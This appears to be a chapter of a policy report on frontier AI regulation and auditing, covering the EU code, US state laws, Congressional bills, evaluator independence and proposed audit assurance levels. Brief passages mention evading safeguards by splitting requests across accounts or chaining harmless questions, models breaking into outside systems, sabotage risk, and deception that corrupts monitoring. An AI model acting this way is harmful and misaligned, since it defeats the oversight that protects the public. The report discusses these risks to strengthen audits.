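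Much of the safety chapter comes from company practice. A signatory writes a framework, defines tiers of risk partly by what a model can do, and leaves a safety margin, as Anthropic did with effective compute in 2023. Several other requirements were new for most developers. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model's risks and the measures taken against them. Outside evaluators must test the model unless the developer shows that it is similar enough to one already known to be safe, or cannot find qualified evaluators. Security measures must account for insiders as well as outside thieves. Signatories must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

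The code also contains a version of the conditional pause. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take appropriate measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. The signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but unlike under Anthropic's 2023 policy, it must justify them to a regulator, and the underlying duty to reduce risk is law.

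Signatories need only publish a summary of their framework, and only to the extent that this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. That may explain why Mistral could sign the code and still have no public framework in mid-2026. The public may see less under the code than under SB 53, although a regulator can see more.

### How much of a company policy is now law

In February 2026, Karnofsky concluded that governments had required companies to have a policy but had not required any particularly ambitious safeguard. The main measures can be compared on the features that mattered most in the 2023 company policies.

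| Measure | Binding? | Published framework | Specific safeguards | Outside audit | Halt at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Yes, but mainly a duty to report | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and release framework (2026) | No | No | None in the order; the framework is secret | No, but the government tests cyber abilities | None in the order |
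| White House accord (2026) | No | Only a roadmap for technical controls | No | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act (from 2025) and code of practice | The Act is; the code is one way to comply | A summary where needed; the full text goes to the regulator | In part, mainly for security | No, but outsiders test most models | Yes, at limits the developer sets |

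Karnofsky was right about the United States. None of the American measures requires protections as strong as those Anthropic's first policy required before the company could release an ASL-3 model. A developer in California could comply by adopting a weak safeguard and describing it accurately. Illinois passed its audit requirement after he wrote, but an audit checks a company's conduct and does not itself protect against misuse or theft.

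His conclusion fits Europe less well. Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks, which is more than a duty to have a policy, and the code names threats that security must address. The code requires more than many companies had promised in their own frameworks but less than Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4, so whether it counts as ambitious depends on the comparison. The column on halts has a similar weakness, because the developer still chooses where to set the European limit, even though it is the only legally binding one.

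### Three bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would fill some of the gaps in the table. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

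- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government this power to block models, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

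The MONITOR Act would go furthest on release. It matches the licence to deploy that Anderljung and colleagues described in 2023, and would make the company wait for a decision instead of requiring the government to find a reason to intervene. The SAFE AI Act would go further overall, because its limits on the growth of capabilities could affect a model during training, before release. Christiano suggested that kind of limit in 2023.

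Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's latest trend continued for that long, the length of task leading models can complete would double five times, a 32-fold increase. Lawmakers already had trouble keeping up. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. None of the three bills is law, and the president opposed federal legislation when he signed the accord.

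### What the order of events can show

Company policies influenced the content of these laws. SB 53 and the European code call for capability thresholds, matching protections and a named process for deciding whether to go ahead, all of which appeared in company policies first. Stelling and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that new legislation was building the companies' frameworks into reporting requirements. Without those frameworks, legislators might have written requirements closer to those in ISO/IEC 42001 or SB 1047.

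It is much harder to show that company policies caused the laws to pass. European legislators agreed on binding duties in December 2023, when only Anthropic had adopted a full policy. They did not need to see voluntary standards succeed first, though they later used those standards to fill in the details. In the United States, the accord and the December bills came after months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems. Those incidents probably explain the timing better than the policies companies wrote in 2023.

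The claim that voluntary standards prevented stronger laws needs evidence about what would have happened without them. Trump's praise for self-policing is consistent with that claim, but he had revoked Biden's order and resisted new rules long before the accord. If the companies had refused to sign, the most likely result in September 2026 might have been no agreement. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 also did not depend on companies having adequate policies. The proposal by France, Germany and Italy is better evidence that governments may prefer self-regulation when someone offers it, although those three governments lost the argument.

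Even the state laws are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Suppose someone in 2023 thought company standards were equally likely to help or hinder regulation, and gave a law like SB 53 a 60% chance of passing if they helped and a 40% chance if they hindered. When California passed SB 53, this person should have raised the probability that the standards had helped from 50% to 60%. If the New York and Illinois laws were two more independent successes, they would raise it to 77%. But Ziosi notes that SB 53 inspired both laws, so they should raise it by much less.

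The accord may soon provide a better test, because it and the December bills address some of the same problems. If the White House argues that the bills are unnecessary because companies have already promised auditors and board committees, critics will have a direct example of voluntary standards being used against legislation. If Congress instead makes those audits compulsory and adds a power to block releases, the accord will have done what supporters hoped company standards would do in 2023.

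## Who should write the standards and check that they are met?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Somebody still has to decide what the auditors should check and who is fit to do it. The people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that built it, which gains from lenient rules. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they usually need the company's permission to see anything important, and they often need its money.

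Suppose a company's engineers discover that users can get around a model's filters by splitting a dangerous request across several accounts. The engineers could write an excellent test for this weakness, but they would know that the release would be delayed if the model failed. An outside evaluator would gladly use the test but might never learn of the weakness.

### Four kinds of author

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after making their promises at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund the Forum, which lets rival companies compare safety methods, including details that could help an attacker if made public.

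The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) illustrates what this knowledge can contribute. Outsiders can rarely repeat all of a company's tests, so they often start with results that were surprising or close to a danger threshold. They can also ask whether a test about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. But the Forum treats outside assessment as an addition to internal work, and developers decide when to invite assessors and how deep the assessment goes. The report doesn't cover broader auditing, so a company could follow its suggestions without ever showing an outsider how it decided to release a model.

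Non-profit evaluators can write new tests quickly and don't profit when a model sells, but they are very small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts METR's staff at 21 to 50 and estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier models. Most evaluators get the same access as ordinary customers. Those with more access usually work under confidential contracts, and some companies don't even name the evaluators they used. A developer may also withhold its next model from an evaluator whose findings embarrassed it.

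In December 2025, METR, RAND and six other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common terms. Under its first standard, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, choose their own methods and do not accept payment that depends on the result. This should help an evaluator refuse bad terms, though a developer can still look for another evaluator that will accept them.

Formal committees and government institutes have different weaknesses.

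| Author | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, through the Frontier Model Forum | Highest, especially on security and unreleased models | Months | Low; the members pay | Low; the members choose what to publish |
| Non-profit evaluators | High on testing, lower on how companies work inside | Weeks or months | No stake in sales, but they need access | Low; they answer to boards and donors |
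| Formal committees | High on risk management, short of frontier AI specialists | Years | Mixed; employers often pay for members' time | National votes and public comments, but drafting is hard to follow |
| Government institutes | High in Britain; the American institute has far fewer resources | Months | Free of company money, but exposed to politics | They answer to elected governments, though most publish little about their tests |

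### What the British and American institutes can demand

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had created earlier that year, and the American one was part of NIST.

Both governments later removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than bias and free speech. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and was also given the job of protecting American companies from foreign rules that the department considered burdensome. These roles are awkward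 to combine, because CAISI may have to tell the same companies that their models are dangerous.

A change of name doesn't make AISI's tests worse. After the change, AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, ran the cyber tests that supported OpenAI's Critical rating. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and CAISI have both found safety problems before a release, and developers then fixed them.

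Neither government gave its institute the power to require developers to provide access to a model. Developers have given access by agreement, and Trump's June 2026 order kept its testing process voluntary. If a developer refuses, an institute can test only the product that customers use, not an unreleased model or the released one without its safeguards.

The European Commission has more legal power to test models than Britain does, although Britain has the larger testing institute. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses.

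### Conflicts of interest and what disclosure does about them

Several people who began this work in 2023 had close ties to the companies they hoped to restrain. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, advised ARC Evals while it was evaluating Anthropic's models and considering whether to certify AI companies. He later helped METR design responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its policy that removed the general promise to pause. Christiano, the other adviser, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, when he left to lead safety work at the US institute. He and Barnes had worked at OpenAI.

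ARC Evals described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a partnership, and its homepage did not mention payment or who could publish the results. METR, as the group is now called, has since said it takes no payment from companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The terms of access probably mattered more than money, as the limits on the team's GPT-4 tests had shown.

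Because Karnofsky disclosed the conflicts of interest arising from his marriage and finances, readers knew when to look for a second opinion. When he argued in 2026 that a unilateral pause would achieve little, they could check the argument with someone who had nothing to gain from it. But disclosure doesn't show how much a conflict has affected someone's judgement, and that person may not know either. It also leaves them in the same job, with the same incentives.

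A second opinion is harder to find when many experts have similar ties. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, which Scott Singer led and Ziosi helped to write, lists 18 writers and advisers. According to its notes, one now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, two moved to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and one moved to the California office that receives incident reports under the law. People who write rules for AI companies may reasonably expect to work for one later. These moves don't show that the report is biased, and the state office presumably gained someone who understands the subject.

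Stricter rules can keep people with conflicts of interest away from the decision. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They wouldn't exclude everyone with a tie, because many frontier AI experts own shares in these companies and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Someone who had recently left a developer could still do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such tie.

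### What an audit would examine

Testing a model might show whether it can break into a particular network. An audit checks whether the company's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet a standard. The audit therefore also has to cover the company's other models, its staff and its computers.

For example, testers might find that a company's chatbot reliably refuses to help with weapons. They could be right about the chatbot and still be badly wrong about the company:

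- Staff may be using a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions.
- An engineer may have loosened a filter the week after the test.
- The chatbot may answer a series of harmless-looking questions that an automated agent combines into a dangerous plan.
- A thief may be able to copy the weights from a poorly protected research server and run the model without any filters.

To catch these problems, an auditor would compare the tested model with the one in use, read the records of release decisions, and interview the people who made them. The auditor would also check records of computing use, because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean the company trained a model it hasn't mentioned.

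Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit would know how much it could have missed. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models; staff who do not follow the documents |
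| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | More of the model's workings, plus logs, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the areas sampled; skilled fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised hardware |

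They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and, fairly soon, level 2 for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet practical. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was among the first audits to reach level 1, where the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Even a level 3 audit would add only a few percent a year to the cost of training a model at the licensing threshold suggested by Anderljung and colleagues.

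A spy could bribe an auditor who can copy model weights, so companies may insist that auditors work on site, use monitored computers, or each see only part of the sensitive material. The company shouldn't see the auditor's private tests, since it could train a model to pass them. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

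### Who pays the auditor

Publicly traded companies pay private accounting firms to check their accounts, and investors rely on the results. This shows that outsiders can review very sensitive information without publishing it. But these audits have also failed badly. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

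Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The PCAOB writes standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work, and can bar them from auditing. The law that created it also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains.

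AI auditors would find it hard to meet even the existing rules on independence. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question if one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and they all paid it the same amount, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor could reduce that share by taking on other kinds of work, but if it sold consulting to the same companies, it would have the same conflict of interest as Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting to Enron while auditing it.

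Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies instead pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum arranging the first contributions. Six level 2 audits would cost around $6 million or more, less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget. A common fund would weaken the link between what a company pays and the result of its audit. But if the companies also controlled the budget and chose the auditors, they could still jointly avoid strict ones.

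Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects the accuracy of their reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result can't be attributed to payment alone. AI companies could adopt all of the changes, though random assignment would require more qualified auditors than there are now.

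Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This would work better for ordinary business losses than for a catastrophe that the insurer couldn't afford to cover.

Who pays auditors would matter less if they had detailed rules to apply. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting standards, while AI auditors mostly have the developer's own policy and laws that require the developer to have one. A company with a weak policy could therefore pass easily.

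### Who decides who is qualified

The companies that signed the White House accord set their deadline for hiring auditors before anyone had agreed who was qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already pointed out in November that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, just as it could by paying for a thorough investigation. Desai asked for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on the quality of audits.

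Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so rules like these could bring it business and keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to another audit firm, A-LIGN, openly argues as part of its case that a credible market would protect careful auditors from firms that undercut them. These auditors may still be right despite their commercial interest, because if every report looks the same to customers, a company has little reason to pay for the more thorough one.

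The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents and works on insuring them, have started to offer a service that combines a standard security examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Both organisations stand to gain if the service becomes the norm. It should help a business decide whether to buy an AI agent, but it isn't designed to show whether a developer should train its next model.

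The largest developers want to create an accreditor themselves. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. By September, OpenAI was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

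Three AI developers plan to create an authority that would decide who is qualified to audit them. They modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the industry, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. The AI companies, however, plan to start without government oversight, and nobody has set out what their authority could do to a member that broke the rules. Stan reports that they originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

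Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere competes with these labs and its safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded. A small company has reason to resist fair rules that it would struggle to meet, as well as rules designed to exclude it.

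Brundage and colleagues wanted something closer to the PCAOB. A non-profit would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The non-profit could pay more than a government agency, and many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. To check quality, it could give two auditors the same evidence and see whether they reached the same conclusion. They also proposed limited legal protection for careful auditors, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous models for fear of a lawsuit.

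This proposal also has backers with a stake in it. Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched a non-profit called AVERI to promote such audits, as described in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). His many co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions, all of which might do some of the auditing.

Government-funded research centres could do the checking without being paid by developers. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the classified cyber testing under Trump's 2026 order. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they would be better at catching a developer's mistakes than at resisting pressure from the government agency that funds them.

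### Industry drafting and public drafting

The best case for letting companies draft the standards is that they see problems first and can respond quickly. If someone finds a new way to remove a model's safeguards, engineers at several companies could agree on a test for it within weeks, without publishing the method. Companies also know which requirements are practical. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open.

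The best argument for public drafting is that people outside the AI companies bear the risk. An engineer may be the right person to estimate that releasing a model adds a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, but has no special authority to accept that risk for everyone else. A public body can be required to publish its reasons and answer objections, and voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. It could still borrow test methods from companies, as Bremer's distinction between technical and regulatory standards suggests.

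A government regulator isn't necessarily independent of the companies it oversees. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, American aviation officials had let Boeing do much of the work of certifying its own aircraft. An AI regulator without enough specialists could similarly come to rely on AI companies to certify their own systems.

Auditors could gather evidence on this question by repeating the tests behind companies' release decisions. If they repeated 100 tests and disagreed with the company's conclusion in only two, that would be a good reason to let companies keep designing the tests. If they disagreed in 20, and the company had been too lenient in 18 of those, honest error would be a poor explanation. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 18 out of 20 would be too lenient only about once in 5,000 times.

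The case for industry drafting would also be stronger if the Frontier Model Forum or the planned authority adopted a rule that one of its founders didn't yet meet, and then held that founder to it. The case for public drafting would be stronger if government institutes kept finding serious problems that companies had missed, and if they could update their standards within months and keep them through a change of government. AISI and CAISI have found some such problems, but the European delays and the repeated redirection of NIST's work suggest that public standards are hard to update quickly and keep in place.
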